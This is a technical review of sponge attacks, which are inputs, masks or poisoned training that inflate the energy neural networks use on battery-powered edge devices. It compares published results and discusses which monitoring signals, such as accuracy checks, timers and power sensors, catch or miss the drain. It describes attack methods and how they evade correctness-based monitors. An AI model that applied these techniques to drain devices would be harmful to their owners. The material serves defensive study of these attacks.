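# Defending battery-powered edge AI against energy-draining attacks: cost monitoring and its limits

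## How an attacker can drain a battery through a neural network

An edge device is a computer that processes data near where it is produced, instead of sending it to a data centre. Phones, fitness trackers, wildlife cameras and drones are examples, and most of them run on batteries. Many now carry a neural network that was trained on larger machines. The device only performs inference, which is one run of the trained network on one input, such as a camera frame or a second of sound. Every inference uses battery energy, and for some combinations of network and hardware the amount depends on the input. A sponge attack exploits that dependence to increase the energy or time a network spends on an inference, often without changing the answer.

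Security engineers classify attacks by the property they damage. Stealing private data breaks confidentiality, and altering a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads the speed limit breaks integrity. An attack breaks availability if it stops a system from doing its job on time or at all, as draining its battery does. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a sensor that runs out of power before its mission ends because its model draws ten times its budgeted energy. A server recovers when a similar attack stops, but a drained battery stays empty, and someone may have to travel to the device to replace it.

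The harm depends on how much the attack increases the energy used per inference and on how much of the device's energy goes into inference. Energy inflation is the energy per inference under attack divided by the energy per inference on the matching clean input. Suppose a camera has a 36,000-joule battery, runs one inference a second at half a joule each, and uses a tenth of a watt for everything else. Its battery lasts 16.7 hours without an attack. With an energy inflation of 2, it lasts 9.1 hours. With an inflation of 1.03, it loses less than half an hour, and with an inflation of 30, it would last forty minutes if the hardware could still run one inference a second. Researchers have reported effects of these last two sizes, for different kinds of network.

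### Where an inference spends its energy

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives, called activations, by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The energy a network uses therefore depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the hardware performs and how often it fetches numbers from memory. Fetching a number uses far more energy than arithmetic. In the chip simulator built for *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), fetching one 32-bit number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules, while multiplying two numbers takes 3.7. The hardware also draws some power whenever it is switched on, so a longer inference uses more energy even if the hardware is idle for the extra time.

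Designers have found many ways to avoid unnecessary operations and fetches, but nearly all of them save less energy, or none, when the input is unusual. Shumailov and colleagues call the difference between typical and worst-case energy use the energy gap, and sponge attacks exploit this gap. It has four main sources.

Many image networks pass their internal values (activations) through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so some specialised chips skip the multiplication and its memory traffic. The share of activations that are not zero is called activation density, and the share that are zero is activation sparsity. If an input raises a layer's activation density from 60 to 70 per cent, such a chip does about 17 per cent more multiplications for that layer. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and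 Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) measured activation density after the ReLU layers of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. It was 59 per cent for ordinary photographs and 71 per cent for their most effective attack images.

The images that took a lot of energy to process had large areas of even colour. A layer that detects patterns responds weakly to a surface without any, so its outputs cluster close to zero. Batch normalisation, the next step in these networks, then rescales and shifts the outputs, more often upwards than downwards. A small upward shift makes the whole cluster positive, so ReLU sets none of it to zero. For the same reason, some harmless scenes also take a lot of energy. The densest ordinary photographs Müller and Quiring found in a standard collection had a density of 68 per cent on the same network, slightly above the attack images of 2020.

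The units of a spiking neural network communicate through brief binary events called spikes. Each unit adds up its input and emits a spike when the total passes a threshold. When no input arrives, there is little to compute. Engineers estimate energy use by counting synaptic operations (SynOps), one for each connection a spike reaches. Ten extra spikes from a unit with a hundred outgoing connections therefore add a thousand SynOps. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) assumes 23.6 picojoules per SynOp, which puts the extra energy at 23.6 nanojoules.

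**Early exits and other conditional computation.** Some networks vary the amount of computation they do for each input. A multi-exit network has a small classifier after each block of layers and stops as soon as one of them is confident. If there are four equal blocks and an easy image exits after the first, an image that keeps the early classifiers' confidence low needs four times as much computation. Other networks skip whole layers, drop the uninformative patches of an image, or use lower-precision arithmetic where they can. Gu and colleagues describe DeSparsify, an attack that forces patch-dropping networks to keep every patch. It raises the number of operations by 44 to 100 per cent without changing the predicted class.

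**Some stages use more energy when they have more items to process.** An object detector proposes many candidate boxes, then removes duplicates by comparing boxes that overlap. In the worst case it compares every pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. Software that follows objects from frame to frame matches every new detection against every existing track, and false tracks can accumulate. A text generator runs once for each token, or word fragment, until it produces an end marker, so an input that delays the end marker makes it run more times.

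These sources differ in how much extra energy an attacker can make the device use. A text generator with no limit on its output has no fixed ceiling. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy-Latency Attacks* that attacks on skipped zeros, spikes and conditional computation do have one, which is the energy the network uses with every saving switched off. That ceiling can be low. In simulations by Shumailov and colleagues, skipping zeros cut ResNet-18's energy use on ordinary images to 87 per cent of the unoptimised figure, so an input that removed the whole saving could add only about 15 per cent.

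### Why a dense network on ordinary hardware offers little

An image classifier usually scales every picture to the same size and then performs the same multiplications on it. A standard graphics processor performs these multiplications even when one of the numbers is zero. With no early exits and no growing lists, a blank wall and a crowded street take nearly the same energy to process, so an attacker can do almost nothing to increase it. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that image classifiers of this kind are vulnerable only on hardware that exploits fine-grained sparsity. On graphics processors, the differences were too small for them to observe reliably, so their image results come from the simulator.

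te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, checked the same point from the network's side. They exchanged ReLU for a variant that lets small negative values through, so that hardly any activation is exactly zero. The estimated energy rose close to its maximum for every input. Such a network is safe from this attack because its owner already pays the worst-case price every time, which is a poor bargain on a battery.

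Running a dense model on an ordinary processor does not protect stages whose work grows with the number of items they handle. A translation model still uses more energy when it outputs more words, and a detector that sorts its bounding boxes on the device's main processor uses more energy when there are more boxes.

### How the attacker reaches the device

Gu and colleagues distinguish what makes a computation use more energy from how an attacker triggers it. An attacker can remove the same zeros, and so add the same multiplications, by changing either the image or the network. The two methods require very different access, and their damage lasts for very different lengths of time.

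The least intrusive method is to alter the scene in front of the sensor. An attacker can place a printed pattern in a camera's view or project one onto a surface without touching the device. The pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and much of the literature has not tested whether it does. The proposal for Groundswell, an attack that Gu and colleagues review, includes a sticker on the camera lens, but the attack was evaluated only in software.

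A second route is to manipulate the input data after capture, through a file that the user opens, text sent to an assistant, or a sensor stream that malicious software alters on its way to the network. The attacker controls exact values and can make changes too faint to notice. Per-input attacks compute a new disturbance for each input, which takes time and computing power. Other attacks use one fixed disturbance for every input.

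The third route is through training. If a company hands training to an outside contractor or lets many participants contribute updates, the contractor or a participant can train the network to use more energy than necessary, as *Energy-latency attacks via sponge poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated. An attacker can also alter the weights of a finished model before the device receives it, or flip bits in the device's memory. Attacks through training or weights are persistent attacks because the device uses extra energy on ordinary inputs, even with no attacker nearby, until someone repairs or replaces the model.

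How much energy an attacker can drain depends on what they know about the network as well as what access they have. The strongest attacks use the network's weights to calculate which changes to an input will increase energy use the most. Attackers without the weights can only submit inputs and time the responses, or prepare inputs on a different network and hope they also work on the target.

### How this differs from flooding a device with requests

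In a classical denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends enough requests to fill the target's network connection or memory, and the defender counts requests and blocks whoever sends too many. A sponge attack instead raises the energy each input consumes, so the number of inputs can stay the same. A camera under attack can still analyse one frame a second, with each frame of normal size and format. Shumailov and colleagues therefore stress that limiting the request rate is not enough.

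Gu and colleagues consider sponge attacks most similar to algorithmic-complexity attacks on conventional software. In those attacks, a short, valid piece of text sends a search routine down a very slow path, so one request uses as much computation as thousands of ordinary ones. In a sponge attack, the slow path is inside the neural network, where filters on the network connection cannot detect it.

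Early attacks on batteries were closer to flooding. In 1999 Frank Stajano and Ross Anderson described sleep deprivation, in which an attacker keeps interacting with a battery-powered device so that it never enters its low-power state. In 2004 Thomas Martin and colleagues studied battery attacks on mobile computers and distinguished three kinds: repeated requests for service, valid tasks that need a lot of power, and changes to the device's own programs. Inputs that make a neural network use more energy are a later form of the second kind, and tampered models are a later form of the third. *Sponge Examples*, which Anderson co-wrote, applied the idea to neural networks. The team's short announcement on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *How to jam neural networks*, described availability as a property that earlier attacks on machine learning had not targeted.

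### The original results and the dispute over their size

Shumailov and colleagues released their paper in 2020 and published it at a security conference in 2021. They used two methods to search for inputs that take a network more energy or time to process. A genetic algorithm tested a pool of inputs, kept the tenth that used the most energy or time, and recombined them over many rounds. It could work from measurements of time or energy alone. A gradient-based method, which they used only on images, needed the network's weights. They measured energy use on a processor and a graphics card, and used a simulator to estimate it for a chip that skips calculations involving zeros.

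The attack raised energy use most in language models. For one English-to-German translator, the graphics card used 8.6 joules on natural text and 239 joules on a sponge input of the same length, a factor of 28. On the simulated chip, the factor was 31. Two other translators reached factors of 31 and 26 on the graphics card, and an English-to-French one only 4. On one test of language understanding, the factor rose from 9 for short inputs to 27 for the longest, while on two others the graphics card used between 1.1 and 2.2 times the normal energy. The main cause was the larger number of tokens, because unfamiliar strings break into more tokens (a single typing error turned one sixteen-letter word from four tokens into seven) and the attack also made the translators write far longer outputs. Inputs made for one translator and tried on others raised energy use by factors of only about 1.8 to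 2.8. Attack inputs of 50 characters raised the response time of Microsoft's online translation service from one millisecond to as much as six seconds.

On seven image classifiers the same paper reports an increase of 1 to 3 per cent.

te Lintelo and colleagues later wrote that they had "failed to reproduce" the results of *Sponge Examples* and that its complete code was not public, and they left the method out of their comparison. The remark has grown in the retelling. Gu and colleagues credit them with finding an increase of at most about 3 per cent on image classifiers, as though this were a new and lower measurement. It is the figure from the original paper, which te Lintelo and colleagues repeat when they describe earlier work. Their own experiments concerned image models, so the failed attempt gives little reason to doubt the factor of 30 for translation.

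Two other groups did get the image attacks to run. Müller and Quiring rebuilt both methods, and their activation densities differed from the published ones by an average of 0.038 for the genetic method and 0.023 for the gradient-based one, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the seven networks. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues estimated energy on two classifiers and also tested Müller and Quiring's flat images. The table compares some of their results with the original ones. All are simulator estimates, and the clean figure is an average over ordinary images.

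| Test | Network and images | Attack | Clean (mJ) | Attacked (mJ) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | gradient-based | 51.75 | 53.36 | +3.1% |
| Shumailov and colleagues | MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | gradient-based | 85.08 | 87.51 | +2.9% |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | genetic | 50.86 | 51.73 | +1.7% |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | gradient-based | 50.86 | 48.14 | −5.3% |
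| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | flat images | 50.86 | 52.43 | +3.1% |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | gradient-based | 82.34 | 79.04 | −4.0% |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | flat images | 82.34 | 82.79 | +0.5% |

The gradient-based method is unreliable, and in the re-test it produced images that took less energy to process than ordinary ones. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to its starting point, which might also explain a failed reproduction. There is little dispute left about the size of the effect. Input attacks on these image classifiers increase energy use by a few per cent at most, which would be hard to notice on the camera in the example above.

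### What later work has found

Attacks on vision systems have had larger effects when the network's energy use varies more. Gu and colleagues list EREBA, an attack on networks that adapt their depth, with energy increases of up to 2,000 per cent, and attacks that raised the energy use of spiking networks by factors of 1.4 to 2.2. Attacks on detectors and trackers also cause large increases, although researchers mostly measure these in time instead of energy. Groundswell raised the number of candidate boxes in one detector from 101 to about 19,000. Total processing time rose far less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, and the detector found only 18 per cent of the objects it had found before. On a small computer of the kind used in robots, SlowTrack increased the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, and also ruined tracking accuracy.

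Attacks on box counts may also be less practical than they appear from such numbers. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four such attacks on fifteen versions of the YOLO family of detectors. None carried over from one version or model size to another, so an attacker would need to know exactly which detector the device runs. They also calculated that when a graphics processor sorts the boxes, no attack could produce enough of them to cause a delay of even a tenth of a second.

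Attacks on zero-skipping work only on devices that skip zeros, and it is unclear how many real devices do. te Lintelo and colleagues observe that the zero-skipping chips cited in earlier sponge papers existed only as simulations. Phones provide some physical evidence. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites increases in battery consumption of 14 to 21 per cent on two generations of Snapdragon phone processors, with no loss of accuracy, and te Lintelo and colleagues cite a study in which a poisoned model emptied the batteries of low-end phones 15 per cent faster. However, phone hardware varies widely, and *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on mobile AI, lists that variety among the limits on how practical these attacks are. A model that wastes energy on a chip built to exploit sparsity may use no extra energy on another phone.

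## Why checking the answers does not reveal the drain

Most checks on a working neural network test whether its answers are right, whether the network is confident in them, and whether a second network agrees. Correctness-based monitoring uses only these checks. It can catch a broken sensor or an attack that makes a camera misread road signs, but no improvement would let it catch an attack that changes only how much energy the network uses.

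A network gives an answer f(x) to an input x and uses energy c(x) to produce it. A monitor that receives only answers computes m(f(x)). If an attacked input x′ gets the same answer as x, then m(f(x′)) equals m(f(x)), however far c(x′) is above c(x). A longer record of answers does not help either, because if every answer is unchanged, the record is the same as it would be without the attack.

How far this argument holds depends on what the device reports as its answer. An attacker has to preserve only the class name if the device reports nothing else, but also has to keep the scores within their usual range if it reports a score for every class. Gu and colleagues likewise say in their survey that a monitor of task quality may miss these attacks unless it also records something else, such as timing, confidence or a shift in the data.

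Wrong answers are not a reliable sign of high energy use either. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) studied multi-exit networks. One standard attack designed to cause errors cut a network's accuracy from 87 to 1 per cent, but the network did less work than before because it was confident in its wrong answers and stopped sooner.

### What four common checks would show

An owner measures accuracy by running the network on stored inputs with known answers. An attacker who alters the live sensor stream never touches those inputs, so the score stays the same. A persistent attack raises the energy used to process the stored inputs, but the score may barely change. Gu and colleagues report that the sponge poisoning of Cinà and colleagues raised energy use by a factor of up to 1.57 in chip simulations, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points. A buyer who judged the poisoned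 model on accuracy alone would probably accept it.

Confidence scores are more informative for some attacks than for others. DeepSloth, the attack that Hong and colleagues built for multi-exit networks, works by lowering confidence, so a device that logged the scores at each exit would record hardly any high ones at the early exits. But such a log also shows where the network stopped, and therefore how much work it did, so keeping it is already a form of cost monitoring.

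In a spiking network, the predicted class is the one whose output unit fires most often. The per-input attack in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* raises the spike counts of both the original class and the other classes. An alarm triggered by a low winning count would therefore probably not go off, though one triggered by a small lead over the runner-up might work better. The paper does not report the winning count or the lead.

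Running a second network and comparing answers adds little. If an attack changes neither network's answer, the two agree as often as before. A second network of the same size also doubles the energy used per input, a larger increase than several of the attacks below cause. When an attack does change answers, the comparison helps only if the two networks normally agree. Two networks that are each right 76 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 48 per cent of inputs without any attack.

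Response time is an unreliable measure of energy use, though a timer can detect an attack when the extra energy comes from extra steps. Hong and colleagues tested DeepSloth on a network whose first part ran on an edge device and the rest in the cloud. On the easier of two image collections, DeepSloth raised the average response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds, because the device now had to send nearly every image to the cloud.

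A timer misses the extra energy use when the hardware takes the same steps but uses more energy on each. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues ran one matrix multiplication on a data-centre graphics processor with different numbers in the matrices, and the power varied by up to 67 per cent (*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, 2022). *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports that the multiplication in that test ran about 4 per cent slower with random values than with fixed ones. The random values therefore used roughly 74 per cent more energy, but a timer would have shown only the 4 per cent slowdown. The 2026 paper also cites later measurements by Gregersen and colleagues, in which power changed by nearly 40 per cent while the average run time stayed the same to the microsecond.

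These matrices were artificial and were not part of an attack. Real activations probably give an attacker much less room to increase energy use, which would fit with the fact that *Sponge Examples* did not find reliable differences between images on graphics processors.

Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, provides closer evidence from BrainChip's Akida processor, a chip made for spiking networks. The study measured four versions of an anomaly detector that ran the same task but had different built-in defences against misclassification. Energy per inference ranged from 45.1 to 51.4 microjoules and rose almost linearly with the number of spikes. The time on the chip was 1.1 or 1.2 milliseconds for every version, with a spread between runs of 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, so a timer could not have distinguished the version that used the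 most energy from the one that used the least. The experiment shows that energy use can vary on such a chip without a detectable change in time, but not how much an attacker could increase it that way.

Timers also raise false alarms. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrackShield* that processing slows down when a chip overheats or another program competes for it, and that the alarm threshold needs retuning for each type of device.

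### The experiment on three spiking networks

Raptis and Stratigopoulos, who wrote *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, set out to produce a device that keeps giving correct answers on time while its battery drains. They attacked three spiking networks:

- NMNIST: handwritten digits in front of an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. Each recording has 300 time steps of one millisecond, and the test set holds 10,000 recordings.
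- SHD: spoken digits, which a software model of the inner ear converts into spikes. Each recording has 250 steps of four milliseconds, and the test set holds 2,264.
- IBM DVS Gesture: hand gestures in front of an event camera. Each recording has 1,450 steps of one millisecond, and the test set holds only 264.

The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and the settings of its units, but can only add or remove events in the recording before it reaches the network. The per-input attack needs a computer between the sensor and the network to work out the changes for each recording, while the universal attack applies one precomputed mask to every recording.

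Three measures describe how well the attack is hidden. The preservation rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class is the same with and without the attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs whose predicted class matches the true label. Time-to-decision is the first time step at which the eventual winning class leads, and the paper reports how far the attack shifts it. It counts steps of the recording, not processing time on a chip. It can also make an attack seem better hidden than it is, because a class that leads briefly, falls behind and then recovers counts as decided at its first lead.

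The table gives the results on the full test sets.

| Network | Attack | SynOps | Predictions kept | Accuracy | Change in time-to-decision | Estimated energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | per-input | ×1.50 | 99.5% | 98.2% → 97.7% | −31.7 of 300 steps | 3.40 → 5.06 |
| NMNIST | universal | ×1.19 | 91% | 98.2% → 90.2% | +41.6 of 300 steps | 3.40 → 4.04 |
| SHD | per-input | ×1.61 | 99.9% | 76.15% → 76.06% | −26.4 of 250 steps | 0.059 → 0.093 |
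| SHD | universal | ×1.24 | 73% | 76.15% → 65.8% | −6.6 of 250 steps | 0.059 → 0.073 |
| DVS Gesture | per-input | ×2.60 | 98.5% | 86.7% → 85.2% | +5.7 of 1,450 steps | 8.98 → 22.22 |
| DVS Gesture | universal | ×1.09 | 89% | 86.7% → 81.1% | +11.7 of 1,450 steps | 8.98 → 9.79 |

The per-input attack supports the paper's claim about stealth, since on the spoken digits it raised SynOps by 61 per cent while changing two predictions out of 2,264. It is also very hard to carry out. Finding the best changes to the input on a data-centre graphics processor took an average of 1.1 seconds for a spoken digit, 4.6 seconds for a written one and about four minutes for a gesture lasting a second and a half. Raptis and Stratigopoulos treat the attack as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

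They consider the universal mask the realistic threat. Computing it takes about a minute and is done only once, using ten training recordings per class, and applying it takes almost no further work. On the spoken digits, it alters only 304 of 175,000 input positions but adds 24 per cent to the SynOps. However, a fixed mask cannot adapt to how close each recording lies to the boundary between two classes, so it changes some answers. The loss of accuracy understates the number of changed answers. On the spoken digits, about 610 predictions changed, but the number of correct ones fell by only about 230, because many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected an error. On the written digits, the decision came about 42 milliseconds later in a 300-millisecond recording. This delay would not affect a device that waits for the end of the recording, but it might affect one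 that acts as soon as a class takes the lead.

So the attack that hides well is impractical, and the practical one does visible damage to anybody who knows the right answers.

### How much battery the mask would use

For the gesture network, the universal mask adds 808 microjoules to each inference. At one inference a second, or 86,400 a day, it adds about 70 joules a day and 25.5 kilojoules a year. That rate is a little high because each gesture recording lasts 1.45 seconds, so the recordings would have to overlap. Without overlap, the mask would add 48 joules a day.

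Whether 70 joules matters depends on how much energy the rest of the device uses. If the gesture network were the only thing using the 36,000-joule battery from the earlier camera example, the battery would last 46 days without the mask and 43 days with it. If the other electronics drew a constant tenth of a watt, the battery would last less than four days either way, and the mask would shorten that by about 40 minutes. The drain is significant only on a device that uses very little energy for anything else, but that is the kind of device engineers choose spiking networks for.

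These energy figures are all estimates. Raptis and Stratigopoulos counted operations in software and multiplied the count by a published energy-per-operation figure for Intel's Loihi chip. They left out the energy used to update the units' internal state and to keep the chip switched on. They did not run the attack on a chip, which they list as future work.

They also did not deliver the mask through a real sensor. They propose three ways to do so: a stuck-pixel pattern or fixed light in the camera's view, a steady sound near an artificial ear, and a compromised sensor driver. In the experiments, software applied the mask, aligned it exactly with the start of each recording, and could use it to delete events as well as add them. It would be hard to do either with a lamp or a loudspeaker. A compromised driver could do both, but an attacker with that much control over a device may have simpler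 ways to waste its energy.

### Attacks that damage the answers

DeepSloth in its basic form makes a network's answers much less accurate. Hong and colleagues measure how much a network benefits from its early exits with a score called efficacy, which is close to 1 if most inputs stop very early and 0 if none do. When the attacker had full knowledge of one network, the attack cut efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and accuracy from 88 to 13 per cent. A universal version of the attack reduced both by less.

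*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does even more damage. It attacks the object tracker of a self-driving car. The attacker knows the object detector's weights and makes the detector report objects that do not exist. The tracker keeps a lost object in memory for several frames in case it reappears, so false objects pile up. The attack aims to cause delay through changes too faint to see, and the method does nothing to protect the tracker's output.

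In *TrackShield*, which proposes a tracker defence, Gu and colleagues measured the damage on 400 frames of street video. The usual score, multiple object tracking accuracy, starts at 100 per cent and subtracts missed objects, false objects and confused identities as a percentage of the real objects. The video contained 12,075 real object positions. Under attack the tracker missed 8,263 of them, reported 189,508 false ones and confused 752 identities, so the score fell from 57.57 to −1,544.08 per cent. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives a different fall, from 57.19 to 1.08. The test placed no limit on how strongly the attack could alter the images, so a fainter version might do less harm.

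The table compares these attacks with others. The DeepSloth rows all refer to the same network and image collection.

| Attack | Effect on cost | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeSparsify (patch-dropping networks) | operations +44% to +100% | predicted class unchanged |
| Sponge poisoning | energy up to ×1.57, simulated | accuracy within 3 points |
| Per-input attack on spiking networks | SynOps ×1.5 to ×2.6 | at least 98% of predictions kept |
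| Universal mask on spiking networks | SynOps ×1.09 to ×1.24 | accuracy down 5.6 to 10.35 points |
| DeepSloth, tuned to keep answers | efficacy 0.77 → 0.02 | accuracy 88% → 81% |
| DeepSloth, universal | efficacy 0.77 → 0.62 | accuracy 88% → 65% |
| DeepSloth, basic | efficacy 0.77 → 0.01 | accuracy 88% → 13% |
| Groundswell, mild setting | 15.2 → 24.0 ms | finds 64% of the original objects |
| Groundswell, aggressive setting | 15.2 → 41.4 ms | finds 18% of the original objects |
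| SlowTrack | tracking time 3.3 → 140 ms | tracking accuracy 57.57% → −1,544.08% |

Defenders cannot count on wrong answers to reveal an attack. When Hong and colleagues modified DeepSloth to favour the correct class slightly, accuracy recovered from 13 to 81 per cent while the early exits stayed almost useless, so the attack became harder to notice but lost almost none of its effect. Groundswell loses more of its effect when it is made less noticeable. Its mild setting adds only a third as much delay as its aggressive one, and the detector still loses a third of its objects.

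### Why a device can miss a ten-point loss

Some damage is obvious even without the right answers. In the SlowTrack test, the tracker reported an average of 474 false objects per frame in a scene with about 30 real ones, which a simple limit on the object count would flag. A fall in accuracy from 76 to 66 per cent is much harder to notice. Researchers can measure it because every test recording has a correct label. A device in use has no labels to check its predictions against, and an incorrect digit is as plausible an output as a correct one.

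The device could track how often it predicts each class. When Hong and colleagues applied their universal perturbation to images split equally among ten classes, the network classified about 17 per cent of them as "bird", up from 10 per cent. On a wildlife camera, though, a similar rise could come from more birds appearing in spring.

The owner of the spoken-digit network could also check a sample of its predictions by hand. For a 90 per cent chance of noticing the universal mask and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a standard sample-size calculation gives about 160 recordings that a person has to listen to and label. That is feasible for a product with a support team, but not for a sensor on a mountain that transmits one number a day.

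Spot checks with known inputs need far fewer examples, provided the owner can replay the same recordings and knows how the healthy network answered them. Any changed answer is then a warning. If the preservation rate is p and changes occur independently, the chance that n recordings produce at least one changed answer is 1 − pⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one changed answer under the universal mask, the owner needs 10 recordings for the spoken digits, 26 for the gestures and 32 for the written digits. Under the per-input attack, the owner needs about 200 for the gestures and 3,300 for the spoken digits.

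The known inputs also have to enter the system before the point where the tampering happens. If the device feeds them to the network directly from memory, they bypass the sensor and its driver, so the mask is never added to them and the check finds nothing wrong. Holding a test card in front of the camera tests the whole path, but the image varies each time, and some answers will change even without an attack.

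A poisoned model also processes the known inputs, wherever they enter. Its answers can be nearly as accurate as a clean model's, and if it was poisoned before delivery, the owner has no record from before the poisoning to compare them with. The extra energy it uses on those inputs would show up in an energy reading, if the device can take one.

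## Measuring the energy cost of an inference on the device

Cost monitoring means tracking what each inference consumes, and the most direct measure is energy in joules. A device can measure energy at the battery, on the wires that supply the processor or inside the chip. It can also estimate energy from the neural network's activity. A reading at the battery captures everything that drains it, but the energy used by the screen, radio and sensors can hide the effect of an attack.

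### How much an attack adds to the device's total

Suppose a device uses energy E per day without an attack, and a share s of it goes into inference. The inferences then use sE and everything else uses (1 − s)E. An attack with energy inflation r raises the inference part to rsE and leaves the rest unchanged, so the new total is

rsE + (1 − s)E = E × (1 + s(r − 1)).

The battery's capacity is unchanged, so it lasts 1/(1 + s(r − 1)) of its normal life. The table applies this formula to the smallest and largest increases in synaptic operations reported in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, treating them as increases in energy.

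| Share of energy used for inference (s) | Energy inflation (r) | Extra energy used by the device | Battery life compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 16% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 4.5% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 80% | 56% |

The formula assumes that the device runs the same number of inferences as before and the attack affects nothing else. If each inference also takes longer, the processor and memory stay active longer, and the actual loss is larger.

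The same dilution makes an attack hard to measure from the battery. If the device's total energy use rises by a factor R, and inference normally accounts for a share s of that total, the energy inflation of the inference is r = 1 + (R − 1)/s. Any error in R is divided by s, so when s is 0.1, a 1 per cent error in the device's total changes the estimate of r by 0.1, which is more than the effect of the universal mask on the gesture network.

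### Signals from the battery to the network

The table lists the available signals, starting with the one closest to the battery.

| Signal | What it covers | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gauge | the whole device | which part or program used the energy | anyone who controls the operating system |
| Current sensor on a supply line | every part on that line | parts on other lines | whoever controls the processor that reads it, or can touch the wiring |
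| On-chip power sensor | the chip or one block of it | radio, screen and other chips | software with administrator rights |
| Hardware counters | selected events, such as memory accesses | all other events, and the energy of each event | software with administrator rights |
| Run time | how long an inference takes | changes in power | anyone who can alter the inference software |
| Counts of operations, spikes or non-zero activations | the network's own work | idle power and everything outside the network | anyone who can alter the inference software |

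A fuel gauge is a chip that measures the battery's voltage and current and estimates the remaining charge. Most phones have one, but users see only a coarse reading. One per cent of a 4,600 milliamp-hour phone battery is about 640 joules. The universal mask on the gesture network adds 70 joules a day, so it would take nine days to change the displayed charge by one percentage point. Android's analysis tool, Battery Historian, also reports how fast the battery is discharging, but only over 100-second stretches and in steps such as 36, 40, 45 and 52 per cent per hour. An increase of less than about a tenth may not move the reading to the next step.

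A current sensor usually consists of a small resistor in the supply line and a converter that measures the voltage across it. Its usefulness depends on how often it samples. Kaczmarek read the power sensors on the Akida board 1,000 times a second, and an inference took 1.1 milliseconds, so each inference got only one or two readings. Kaczmarek therefore averaged the readings over many inferences. Even these averages varied by 2 to 4 per cent from run to run, so a single run would be enough to detect a 9 per cent increase in energy but not a 3 per cent increase.

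Faster sampling can capture a single inference. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line of a microcontroller (a small, cheap processor) and took 105 million samples a second with an external converter. The resistor wastes energy as heat, 6 per cent of the total if the microcontroller draws 20 milliamps from a 3.3-volt supply. A smaller resistor wastes less but produces a weaker signal.

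Some chips measure their own energy use. Intel processors keep running totals of the energy used by the cores, the graphics unit and the memory. *MAD-EN* (Dipta and Gulmezoglu, 2022) used these totals to detect attacks on a PC. Small battery-powered chips may have nothing similar. In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) built sensors into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. The sensors detect tiny dips in the supply voltage as the network computes, sampling four times per clock cycle of the accelerator. They do not measure energy in joules, so the owner first has to record the normal pattern for comparison.

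Hardware counters record events inside a processor. Dipta and Gulmezoglu point out that current processors can track only three or four kinds of event at once, that reading the counters slows the processor down, and that the available counters change between chip generations. A counter's reading also may not match the measured power. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, ran a program that imitated cryptocurrency mining on a data-centre graphics card. The card drew 87 watts, about twice its idle power, while its utilisation counter read 0 per cent. They treat the mismatch as a sign of malicious software, but the counter also read 0 per cent during their ordinary inference test, so it may have been unreliable. They took ten readings a second, which is too slow to follow an inference that lasts a few milliseconds.

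Timing an inference adds almost no overhead, but it misses attacks that raise power without making the inference take longer, as the measurements on graphics processors and the Akida chip showed.

Counts of the network's own activity are exact, immediately available and unaffected by the screen or radio, but they are useful only if they track energy use. In the spiking experiments, the per-input attack on the written digits multiplied spikes by 1.87 but synaptic operations by only 1.50, because many of the extra spikes came from units with few outgoing connections. The universal mask on the gestures raised spikes by 5 per cent and synaptic operations by 9 per cent. A monitor that counted only spikes would therefore overestimate the effect of the attack on the digits and underestimate that of the mask.

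Synaptic operations are also an incomplete measure of energy, and the estimates for the spiking networks count nothing else. These estimates therefore understate absolute energy use and, if the rest of the chip's consumption stays constant, overstate the relative increase. If a share f of the chip's normal energy per inference does not depend on spikes, and the estimated energy rises by a factor of r, the true factor is 1 + (1 − f)(r − 1). With f at one half, an estimated factor of 2.6 becomes 1.8, and 1.09 becomes 1.045.

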